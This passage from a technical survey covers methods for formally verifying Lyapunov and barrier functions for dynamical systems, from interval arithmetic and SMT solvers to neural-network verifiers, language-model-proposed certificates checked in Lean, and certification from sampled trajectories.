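Interval arithmetic replaces each variable with an interval and calculates with the endpoints. When x runs from 0.1 to 0.9, x² lies between 0.01 and 0.81, and x⁴ between 0.0001 and 0.6561. Hence

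2x² − 2x⁴ ≥ 2(0.01) − 2(0.6561) ≈ −1.29.

This result is inconclusive, even though the true minimum is 0.0198, because the calculation combines the smallest x² with the largest x⁴, and no single x produces both.

Shorter intervals reduce this error. Four cuts are enough:

| Interval | Lower bound on 2x² − 2x⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.31 | 0.0015 |
| 0.31 to 0.55 | 0.0092 |
| 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.0053 |
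| 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.0012 |
| 0.86 to 0.9 | 0.1670 |

On an interval from a to b, the bound is 2a² − 2b⁴, which is positive exactly when b < √a, so each cut is just below the square root of the previous one. Three more intervals, with cuts at 0.0009 and 0.029, extend the proof from 0.1 down to one millionth. But an interval that starts at 0 has the bound −2b⁴, which is negative for every b > 0. Subdividing further always leaves one interval that starts at 0, and the check fails on that interval.

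The factored form 2x²(1 − x²) doesn't have this problem. From 0.1 to 0.9, a single evaluation gives a lower bound of 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038. From 0 to 0.9, 1 − x² is at least 0.19, and 2x² is positive except at 0, where the decrease condition does not apply.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for a state that violates the condition. Many works, including *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026), give it the negated condition as a formula, such as "V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0" on the region in question. That paper also adds a condition for switches between modes of the system. dReal, the solver in most of the earlier examples, combines interval arithmetic with logical search. It discards parts of the region that cannot satisfy the formula and splits the rest. If nothing remains, it returns "unsat", which proves the original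 condition, provided that the solver's code is correct. With a proof assistant such as Lean, only a small core of code has to be trusted.

No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly once they may contain sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore define an easier task with a tolerance δ > 0. The solver must return one of two answers:

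- "unsat": the formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution if each equation or inequality in it may be off by up to δ.

They prove that an algorithm can always do this on a bounded box, for a wide class of functions. The proof uses a grid fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between a state and a nearby grid point, much like the forty samples above.

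When the solver returns "δ-sat", the original condition may or may not hold. For example, the formula 2x² − 2x⁴ ≤ 0 has no solution for x between 0.01 and 0.9, but at x = 0.01 the polynomial is only about 0.0002. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed inequality 2x² − 2x⁴ ≤ 0.001 does have solutions, so the solver may return "δ-sat". Reducing δ to 0.0001 rules out that answer. If the interval started at 0, no choice of δ would rule it out, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium.

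Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" result is still informative, since a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice. This is a good argument for many safety properties, but not for the decrease condition close to an equilibrium, where even a valid Lyapunov function satisfies the relaxed formula for a violation.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from rectified linear units, because each unit is linear once we know whether it is on or off. Suppose that a unit's input w lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli describe the output z = max(0, w) with an extra variable s and a number a that must be 0 or 1:

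w = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ ua, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s must be zero and z = w. If a = 0, then z must be zero. The solver maximizes V(f(x)) − V(x) over one cell of the box at a time, and a negative maximum proves that V decreases throughout the cell. Units whose input cannot change sign in the cell do not need a variable a. If 28 units do need one, there are 268 million on–off combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying each one, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these units.

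The dynamics must be linear as well, which is why Dai and colleagues used a learned piecewise linear model. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead enclose f between two linear functions on each cell. The computed maximum is then an overestimate, so a negative value proves that V decreases under the original equations, but the value can be positive even when V decreases. If V contains squares, as it does with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks, the objective becomes quadratic and generally takes longer to optimize.

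### Bound propagation with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN proves statements of the form F(x) > 0 on a box. It encloses every nonlinear step in the calculation of F between two linear functions. For a rectified linear unit with l < 0 < u, these are

αw ≤ max(0, w) ≤ u(w − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line connects the two ends of the unit's graph, and the lower one passes through the origin. If w can't change sign, the unit is exactly linear and needs no approximation.

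The backward pass starts at the output, where F is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. To bound F from below, the verifier replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the units' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution layer by layer eventually gives

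F(x) ≥ a · x + b for every x in the box.

The minimum of the right-hand side is easy to find, because it occurs where each variable with a positive coefficient is at the low end of its interval and each variable with a negative coefficient is at the high end.

Consider F(x) = 1.1 + x − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.1 − 1 − 1 = −0.9, which is too low to show that F is positive. In the backward pass, the unit max(0, x) has weight −1, so we replace it with its upper line (x + 1)/2 and get F(x) ≥ 0.6 + x/2. The minimum of this line is 0.1, at x = −1, which is also the exact minimum of F. The backward pass gives a tighter bound because it accounts for both terms depending on the same x.

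The verifier gets the limits l and u for each hidden unit by running the same pass on the part of the network that ends at that unit. A pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The verifier can also tune the α values to tighten the final bound, and the α in its name refers to these values. The β refers to extra multipliers it uses when it splits a unit into its on and off states.

If the bound isn't positive, the verifier cuts the box in half and tries again on each half. On smaller boxes, the lines fit more closely and more units keep the same sign. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. Li and colleagues usually cut the side i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where uᵢ − lᵢ is the side's length and aᵢ is its coefficient in the linear bound. If the sides have lengths 2 and 1 and coefficients 0.1 and 3, this rule cuts the shorter side, because the bound varies by 3 along it and by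 only 0.2 along the longer one. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously.

Each small box passes as soon as the verifier proves one of the alternatives in the condition. A box far from the equilibrium might pass because V > c₂, and its neighbor might pass because V decreases. The verifier also uses gradient steps to look for counterexamples, both before it starts computing bounds and while it splits boxes. If it runs out of time with boxes still unresolved, it has neither proved nor refuted the condition.

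### Bounding the gradient

In discrete time the decrease condition only compares two values of V. In continuous time it contains ∇V, which the verifier must bound as a function of the state. For a network with one hidden layer, V(x) = Σ vⱼ tanh(wⱼ · x), the condition concerns

V̇ = Σ vⱼ (1 − tanh²(wⱼ · x)) (wⱼ · f(x)).

α,β-CROWN writes out the chain rule as additional steps in the calculation and bounds those steps like any others. The factor 1 − tanh² is a bell-shaped curve. It could be bounded in two stages, with lines for tanh and then for the square, but Li and colleagues found that this gave loose bounds. For their two-stage training method, they derived lines that enclose the bell-shaped curve directly.

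The products are harder. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, a standard linear lower bound on pq is

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

The error in the linear approximation to pq is exactly (p − p₀)(q − q₀), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, but halving every side of a six-dimensional box creates 64 boxes. In deeper networks ∇V itself contains products of several factors, so the errors build up.

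Finding good levels c₁ and c₂ can require extra computation. Earlier methods found them by bisection, which required a complete verification run for each trial. Li and colleagues adjust them during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂, whichever is closer, just enough to exclude that state. The boxes it has already verified remain valid because the band between the levels has only narrowed.

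The table shows how long dReal and this version of α,β-CROWN took on their networks.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
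| Cartpole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, invariance only | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster on the two-state systems. But going from two states to four raised its time from four seconds to 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor it needed 58 hours just to prove that trajectories stay in the set V ≤ 0.2. It did this by checking that V decreases in an extremely thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, which they would have to cross to get out.

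### Checking one linear piece at a time

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these products by building V only from rectified linear units. Such a network divides the state space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and V is linear on each. Its gradient on a polytope is a constant vector g, so V̇ = g · f(x) and only f needs to be bounded. The paper's tool, also called Hyperlyve, does this with linear bounds and splitting, and tightens the bounds with small linear programs that use the polytope's exact shape.

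Positivity is even simpler to check. A linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner, so evaluating V at the finitely many corners of the pieces is enough to prove positivity.

Hyperlyve finds the pieces by starting from one, crossing each of its faces by switching the units that change sign there, and continuing until it finds no new piece. The second layer subdivides each piece of the first layer independently, so many processor cores can share the work. In the largest test, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million pieces of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while two other tools did not finish in an hour.

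The equilibrium must be a corner of some piece, because a function that is linear on each piece can have an isolated minimum only at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore fix the constant terms of the first layer at zero, which makes all its switching planes pass through the equilibrium.

They also prove that checking either positivity or the decrease condition for such a V is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out violations in every case. For the decrease condition, they start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function G is nonnegative anywhere in a given polytope. They choose dynamics whose components add up to G and a V whose gradient on the polytope is (1, …, 1). Then V̇ = G on the polytope, so the decrease condition is violated exactly where G is nonnegative. Positivity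 would be easy to check if the corners of V's pieces were known, so the difficulty there lies in finding the pieces.

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on the same piecewise linear functions. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 international competition for neural network verifiers, and Vibecheck came second. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor and α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, with a time limit of one hour. All the functions in this table satisfy the conditions outside a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

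| System | States | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, box ±10 | 2 | 9.8 s | 5.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Pendulum with a neural policy | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural policy | 4 | timeout | timeout | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 139.7 s | timeout | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic on a network | 6 | 21.8 s | timeout | 3.4 s |
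| Epidemic on a network | 7 to 10 | timeout | timeout | 3.2–3.3 s |

The system in the first row is the 2011 example that has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. The times for the epidemic examples barely grow with the number of states, but those networks are small. The one for ten states has 107 pieces, compared with 10,868 for the three-state Lorenz system. The robot arm is a better indication of how long harder problems take, and training and checking its V took 53 minutes in total.

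Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every piece that fails, which helps training. For an early Lorenz candidate, each of the three tools found its first counterexample in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve found another 220 in the next nine seconds. Violations are harder to find near the end of training. For a late robot-arm candidate, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find one, while Hyperlyve took 13 seconds.

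Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole domain as certified, but their tests include no condition on its boundary. In the first row of the table, the trajectory from (1, 10) travels far outside the box on which Hyperlyve checked V before converging, as shown earlier, so the certificate doesn't prove convergence from that point. The tests support a claim only about sublevel sets of V that fit inside the domain. The paper's comparison of certified volume with LyZNet and the two-stage method is therefore misleading, because those tools report sublevel sets.

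A smaller gap is that the paper's theorem requires V to decrease only in the interior of each piece, not on the faces between pieces. In three dimensions this is not enough. Let N be the largest absolute value among the three coordinates, and let V = N + max(0, N − 1), which has a crease along the cube N = 1. Smooth dynamics can shrink every state towards the origin except on one circle in the top face of this cube, where they only rotate. V then decreases inside every piece, but a state on the circle goes round it forever. Hyperlyve should still reject this V, because the linear programs it uses for its bounds include the faces.

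### Leaving out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that interval arithmetic's trouble at 0 affects both satisfiability solvers and neural network verifiers. Rounding makes this worse. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that V and V̇ are so small near the equilibrium that numerical errors can give them the wrong sign.

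Many tools therefore skip a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium. Hyperlyve leaves out a cube that extends 10⁻⁶ from the equilibrium in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues put the corresponding distance at about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil (another tool that uses dReal), at 10⁻² for LyZNet, and at 0.1 for the two-stage method after rescaling. These distances aren't directly comparable, because LyZNet covers its neighbourhood with a separate proof based on the linearization and so establishes convergence to the equilibrium itself. Hyperlyve doesn't establish this, despite its much smaller cube.

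The guarantee that remains depends on the shape of the omitted set. If that set is a sublevel set V ≤ c₁, the two continuous-time statements above still imply that every trajectory starting in V ≤ c₂ inside the box enters the omitted set in finite time and never leaves. Entry takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time, because V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt) until then.

Omitting a ball or a cube gives a weaker guarantee, because V may rise inside it and the trajectory may leave it. In continuous time, the trajectory is guaranteed only to stay in the smallest sublevel set that contains the omitted set, assuming this sublevel set lies in the checked region. For V = x²/10 + y² and an omitted square with sides at distance h from the origin, that sublevel set extends to 3.3h along the x-axis. In discrete time, a single step can also jump out of the omitted set, so the bound must include the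 states such a step can reach. Ledesma Martin and Pauli call the result practical stability, which needs further assumptions about f and V.

None of this shows that the equilibrium is stable. For the system x' = 10⁻¹³x − x³, V = x² decreases wherever |x| ≥ 10⁻⁶, so it passes a check with Hyperlyve's margin. But the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, and trajectories settle about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to either side of it. An error that small may not matter to an engineer, but the same behavior inside a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 would.

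Second derivatives can close the gap by providing a condition that doesn't vanish at the equilibrium. In the scalar example, 2x² − 2x⁴ and its slope are both zero at 0, but its second derivative is 4 − 24x². This is positive for |x| < 0.408, so the polynomial is positive there too, except at 0. Interval arithmetic can confirm that the second derivative is positive even on intervals that contain 0, and the five intervals in the table above cover the rest, up to 0.9.

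Liu instead divides by the vanishing factor. When the linearization is stable, this means checking the relative rate of change V̇/V, which for the scalar system is −2(1 − x²), as in the factored form. It approaches −2 at the equilibrium rather than 0. Liu then bounds how much the remaining terms can add to this value within a ball of radius ρ around the equilibrium. If the total stays negative, the proof succeeds in the ball, and dReal or α,β-CROWN only has to check the states outside it. In the scalar example, the remaining terms add at most 2ρ², so the proof works for every ρ below 1 and by itself covers the entire region of attraction.

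## Formulas proposed by language models and proofs checked by computer

Neural networks are slow to check because a verifier has to bound a long chain of nonlinear operations. A short formula can be much easier. Take the system

x' = −x + xy³, y' = −y³ − x²

and the function V = 2x² + y⁴. In V̇ the terms with x²y³ cancel and leave −4(x² + y⁶), so a line of algebra proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. The hard part is finding V. The squared distance from the origin, for example, rises at the state (10, 2).

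This system was easy to construct because V was chosen first. The gradient of V is (4x, 4y³), so V falls when the state moves along (−x, −y³). Adding (xy³, −x²), which is perpendicular to the gradient, changes the motion but not the rate at which V falls.

### Training on systems built backwards

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) used this construction in *Global Lyapunov functions* to produce training data. They generated a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones, each with two to five equations and a known V. Their program multiplied the components of −∇V by random squares, added random multiples of perpendicular vectors, and simplified the result so that V was hard to read off. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned to translate the equations into a formula for V. At test time it proposed up to 50 formulas, and a solver accepted any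 valid V, even if it differed from the one used to build the system.

| Test systems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Built backwards, polynomial | 100% |
| Built backwards, non-polynomial | 87% |
| Random polynomial systems that an SOS search can solve | 73% |
| Random polynomial systems, two to five equations | 10.1% |
| Random non-polynomial systems, two or three equations | 12.7% |

No Lyapunov function was known for the random systems in the last two rows. On the polynomial systems, an SOS search solved 0.7 percent and LyZNet, the best earlier tool, solved 2.1 percent. The highest possible score is unknown because Alfarano and colleagues removed only the systems whose linearization has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, and many of the remaining systems are probably unstable too.

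They also require only V̇ ≤ 0, so proving convergence takes LaSalle's theorem as well. For non-polynomial systems, dReal checked the conditions only in a ball around the origin, although the transformer is meant to find a V that works everywhere.

Training pairs built backwards may be unrepresentative. In principle the construction can produce every system for which V is valid, because any such f splits into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. But it may very rarely produce the systems that people care about. The generator starts from a V that is easy to write down and uses random factors to produce the equations, whereas an engineer starts from equations that are often short but may need a long or unusual V. Alfarano and colleagues warn of this bias and add that building problems from their solutions can favour easy cases. For instance, if f were simply −∇V, the transformer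 would only have to learn integration.

Their results do show a mismatch. The transformer's score drops from 100 to 73 percent on systems that an SOS search can solve, and an SOS search solves only 15 percent of the polynomial systems built backwards. Adding 300 systems generated forwards, with V found by an SOS solver, to the million training pairs raised the 73 percent to 83. The models in the last two rows of the table were trained with this addition. Further training on 1,000 of the transformer's own verified solutions raised its score on random polynomial systems with up to five equations from 9.6 to 11.9 percent.

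*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) tested the transformer on 109 systems from the control literature. The transformer found an acceptable V for 41, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS, a standard SOS package. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because it looks for a V valid everywhere and some of these systems converge only from part of the state space.

Some of the transformer's errors are in the coefficients of its formulas. When Fu and colleagues kept only the terms and refitted the coefficients by convex optimization, its score rose from 41 to 59. In their own method, a small language model proposes terms such as x² or xy, a convex program fits the coefficients at up to 2,000 sampled states, and a local search adds, removes or swaps terms if all proposals fail. This method found an acceptable V for 92 of the 109 systems, but the acceptance test mixes formal and numerical checks,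 so not all of these are certificates.

One of them is easy to prove by hand. For

x' = −6x + 2y, y' = 2x − 6y − 2y³

the method returned V = x⁴ + y⁴. Its rate of change is −24x⁴ + 8x³y + 8xy³ − 24y⁴ − 8y⁶. The two mixed terms add up to at most 8(x⁴ + y⁴), so V̇ ≤ −16V. The textbook solution adds the squares of the two right-hand sides, which gives a much longer formula. (The squared distance x² + y² would have worked too.)

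### Searching for one system at a time

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, train a transformer by reinforcement learning, without training pairs. The transformer writes candidate formulas, and a numerical optimizer searches for states that violate the conditions. The reward is based on the Lyapunov risk of Chang and colleagues and is higher when the violations are smaller. Only the best candidates in each batch influence the update, because the aim is to find one valid formula rather than to raise the average. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas, supplies more candidates. The method found local Lyapunov functions for systems with up to ten state variables, but it requires training a transformer from scratch for each system.

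*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) argues that both transformer methods search locally and can therefore miss the best formula. It formulates the choice of operators, variables and constants as a mixed-integer program and solves it to global optimality.

### Proposing a certificate and proving it

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both to propose certificates and to write proofs. Their system works as follows:

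1. The model receives the equations, the sets involved and any limits on the actions. It proposes a formula for the certificate and, where the task requires one, a policy.
2. The system lists the proof obligations, one for each premise of the theorem behind the task. For a region of attraction, these are the usual Lyapunov conditions on a sublevel set, which must also be closed and bounded, lie in the stated domain and contain all the required starting states.
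3. A test on a few thousand sampled states quickly rejects bad candidates.
4. A router sends each remaining obligation either to satisfiability solvers or to Lean. Polynomial obligations go to the solvers. Obligations that the solvers can't express, such as V growing without bound in all directions, go to Lean. The language model decides about the rest.
5. If a solver finds a true counterexample, the model proposes a new certificate. If the solvers reach no definite answer within 30 seconds, the obligation goes to Lean.
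6. The model writes a Lean proof of the obligation, whose statement it cannot change. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the type of error, its location, what remains to be proved and the names of similar lemmas, and tries again.

The model has six rounds and 15 minutes for each Lean proof, and five candidates and 40 minutes for each system. An audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

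Cao and colleagues tested how feedback affects proof repair, using 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. The model repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error output, and 21 when given the organized feedback in step 6.

### A worked example about safety

Their running example has two states and two actions:

x' = y + u, y' = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v.

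Both actions must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the policy u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²) together with

B = 1 − x² − y².

A barrier function B proves safety but not convergence. It must be at least zero at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts where B ≥ 0 then cannot enter the region where B < 0. The trajectory could still circle forever without approaching the equilibrium.

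There are four obligations. The actions stay within their limits, since z/(1 + z²) is never larger than 1/2 in absolute value. B is at least 0.64 at all starting states. It is negative on the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin. The solvers proved these three. The fourth requires Ḃ > 0 on the circle x² + y² = 1, where

Ḃ = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) − (1.4 − 0.2x²)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

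The solver cvc5 ran out of time on this one, so it was checked in Lean instead. The first proof used a lemma name that Lean could not find, the second applied a lemma incorrectly, and Lean accepted the third. On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms are at least x² + y² = 1. Since |xy| is at most 1/2, the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so Ḃ ≥ 0.3.

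These estimates prove more than the task required. They show that the derivative of V = x² + y² along trajectories is at most −0.3(x² + y²) throughout the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, so in this case every trajectory that starts in the disc converges to the origin. Convergence follows from this bound on V, not from the barrier conditions.

The example also understates what the solvers can do. dReal can handle cosines but needs finite bounds on the variables, and Cao and colleagues did not use it here because the domain is the whole plane. But the fourth obligation concerns only the unit circle, so adding the bounds |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 would exclude none of the relevant points. dReal would then have to return "unsat", given enough time, because the margin of 0.3 is far larger than their tolerance of 0.001.

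### How many systems it verified

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 105 tasks. They collected 233 published examples and kept 80 after removing duplicates, close variants and systems that reduce to simpler ones. They then added 11 harder versions of existing systems and 14 new systems with five to ten states.

In the full run, LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems, 63 of them on the first proposal, without any feedback. When Cao and colleagues repeated the search with only solvers as verifiers, it succeeded on 57 systems, and with only Lean, it succeeded on 60.

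Most of the 81 certificates are barrier functions rather than Lyapunov functions. LLM2Cert verified 52 of the 67 tasks about safety and invariant sets, which use barrier functions, and 29 of the 38 about stability and regions of attraction. It did better on published systems (66 of 80) than on modified and new ones (15 of 25). This may be because the language model saw some of the published solutions in training, but the new systems are also larger on average. If the model did memorize solutions, the proofs would still be valid, but the success rate would be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar systems.

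To compare the verifiers separately from the search, Cao and colleagues gave all 81 certificates to each one, with 15 minutes for each obligation.

| Verifier | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | All (81) | Mean time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers alone | 41 | 18 | 59 | 4 s |
| Lean alone | 30 | 34 | 64 | 579 s |
| Both, with routing | 41 | 40 | 81 | 119 s |

The last row is complete because it contains only certificates that the combination had already proved. The first two rows show that solvers are fast and sufficient for polynomials, and that Lean proved 21 of the other certificates that the solvers could not.

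We can infer little about the systems from the 24 failures. In ten cases time ran out during the Lean stage, and in six the model produced no readable candidate in time. A better model would presumably solve more of them, but *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* proves that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial system is stable.

### Rechecking earlier tools

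Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools, each on the part of the benchmark it supports, for a total of 51 systems. They counted how many systems each tool certified under its own conditions and how many of those certificates passed under the exact conditions.

| Tool | Systems | Own conditions | Exact conditions | LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with the solver Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
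| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barrier functions with bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement-learning search of Zou and colleagues | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF, polynomial networks with an SOS check | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one earlier tool | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Eight certificates failed the recheck. Four came from Fossil and the method of Zou and colleagues, and dReal returned "δ-sat" for these under the exact conditions. Zou and colleagues normally leave out a ball of radius 0.05 around the equilibrium, and Fossil's published Lyapunov example leaves out one of radius 0.01. The other four came from SynNLF, which accepts the rounded output of a numerical SOS solver.

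The eight functions may still be valid, because dReal can return "δ-sat" near an equilibrium even for a valid Lyapunov function, as the previous section explained. The recheck also used the same kinds of verifier as the original tools, so these functions, unlike LLM2Cert's candidates, had no chance of being proved in Lean. The drop from 19 to 11 therefore measures how many of the claims had an exact proof.

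The gap between 19 and 40 depends partly on the set-up. All methods had 40 minutes per system, which is short for tools that train a network. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues needed about two hours to train on the cartpole. Neither that method nor LyZNet was among the five tools. The benchmark also includes eight systems for which Zou and colleagues had published verified formulas, yet their method certified only one of the seven systems it ran on here. This suggests the time limit or the settings limited its results. Earlier tools also certified two systems that LLM2Cert did not.

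### What a machine-checked proof covers

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, guarantees that a proof establishes the stated theorem. In LLM2Cert, the kernel checks the general theorems, such as the one that the barrier conditions imply safety, and the obligations sent to Lean. But solvers proved 253 of the 296 obligations behind the 81 certificates, and 52 of the certificates have no obligation proved in Lean. Those 52 certificates rely on the solvers' code and on the correct translation of the problem for the solvers.

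The stated theorem may also be weaker than a reader expects. One of the benchmark's stability tasks uses the planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y on the quarter disc of radius 10 where x and y are at least zero. The function V = x² + 20,000y² is positive and decreasing everywhere in this quarter disc except at the origin, and Lean could confirm that without any relaxation. But the solution starting from (5, 5), a point in the quarter disc, goes to infinity. The benchmark's region-of-attraction tasks avoid this problem because they require a closed and bounded sublevel set.

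A theorem can also assume facts that still need to be proved. Cao and colleagues assume that each starting state has exactly one trajectory and that it exists for all future time. An earlier stability proof for an inverted pendulum in Rocq, another proof assistant, took the basic theory of differential equations as axioms. Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) proved that theory in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, including the existence and uniqueness of solutions, and applied it to a method that a humanoid robot uses to estimate which way is up. They showed that from every physically possible starting error, the error converges either to zero or to an equilibrium where the estimate points in exactly the wrong direction. Their theorem does not establish which starting errors lead to the wrong estimate.

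That proof concerns a differential equation for the estimation error. Affeldt and colleagues point out that a correct estimate also depends on sensor calibration and the robot's software, neither of which the theorem covers. The same limit applies to every certificate in LLM2Cert. Lean can check that a formula satisfies its conditions for the given equations, but only measurements can show whether those equations describe the machine.

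## Working from trajectories when the equations are unknown

The methods so far need f in a form that a computer can analyse. For many machines we have only measurements, either recorded trajectories or states with the velocities observed there. Infinitely many systems agree with any finite set of measurements, and some of them are unstable. A stability guarantee from data therefore also needs an assumption about what the system does between the measurements.

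Researchers have tried three approaches. The first learns a model of f, bounds its error, and certifies V with a margin large enough to cover that error, which proves that V decreases at every state of a region. The second fits V directly to trajectories and proves only that V works for most starting states. The third assumes more about the system, such as polynomial equations or a particular statistical model, and so needs less data.

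### From samples to every state

The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. With a similar bound on V̇, samples can prove that V̇ is also negative between them, as in the earlier calculation for x' = −x + x³ and V = x² between 0.1 and 0.9. Forty samples were enough there, given the values found at them. To guarantee in advance that a number of samples will be enough, one has to assume that V̇ is −0.0198 at every sample, its closest value to zero on this range. Since the slope of V̇ is at most 2.23 in magnitude, each sample then covers only the states within about 0.009 of it, and covering the range takes 46 samples.

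With six state variables, the same density per axis requires 46⁶ samples, about 9.5 billion. These would still leave the corners of the grid cells uncovered, because the corners are √6 times as far from the centre as the sides are. Covering them takes about 1.9 trillion samples.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, reduce the number of samples in two ways. They use the exact gradient of V, which is known, and apply the Lipschitz bound only to f. For a sample s and any state x,

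∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(s) + L |∇V(x)| |x − s|.

In one dimension the gradient of V cancels, and a sample at s proves that V decreases at every state within |f(s)|/L of s. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the scalar system has Lipschitz constant L = 1.43. The velocity at 0.28 is −0.258, which covers the states from 0.10 to 0.46. The velocity at 0.7 is −0.357, which covers the rest. Two measurements are therefore enough, compared with 46 in the earlier count, which combined the smallest margin, at 0.1, with the steepest slope, at 0.9.

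They also sample more densely only where the proof requires it. Their algorithm divides the region into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with a sample at each corner. A solver then looks for a state at which none of the corner samples is enough to prove that V decreases. If it finds one, the algorithm measures the velocity there. If V rises at that state, the algorithm proposes a new V. Otherwise, it uses the new sample to divide the triangle into smaller ones.

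Hsieh and colleagues report proofs for systems with two and three state variables, using a few thousand samples. In the best case they needed less than 0.01 percent as many samples as an earlier method that spaced them evenly. The proofs cover every point of a chosen region except a small ball around the equilibrium, and establishing a region of attraction still requires a sublevel set that fits inside the chosen region. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although from a much smaller base.

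### A learned model with a margin for its error

The earlier method, from *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022), trains a network φ to imitate f, then trains V together with a policy on this model. The verifier can analyse φ but not f, so V must decrease under φ by enough to compensate for the difference between φ and f.

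Let δ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample, α the largest error of φ at a sample, and K_f and K_φ the Lipschitz constants of f and φ. If y is the sample nearest to x, then

|f(x) − φ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − φ(y)| + |φ(y) − φ(x)| ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

The true rate of change of V differs from the model's by ∇V · (f − φ), which is at most the length of ∇V times this error. If that length never exceeds M,

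∇V · f(x) ≤ ∇V · φ(x) + M(α + (K_f + K_φ)δ).

So it is enough to prove ∇V · φ ≤ −β for some β larger than the last term. When the system has a control input, the samples must cover combinations of states and actions, which adds dimensions to the sampled space.

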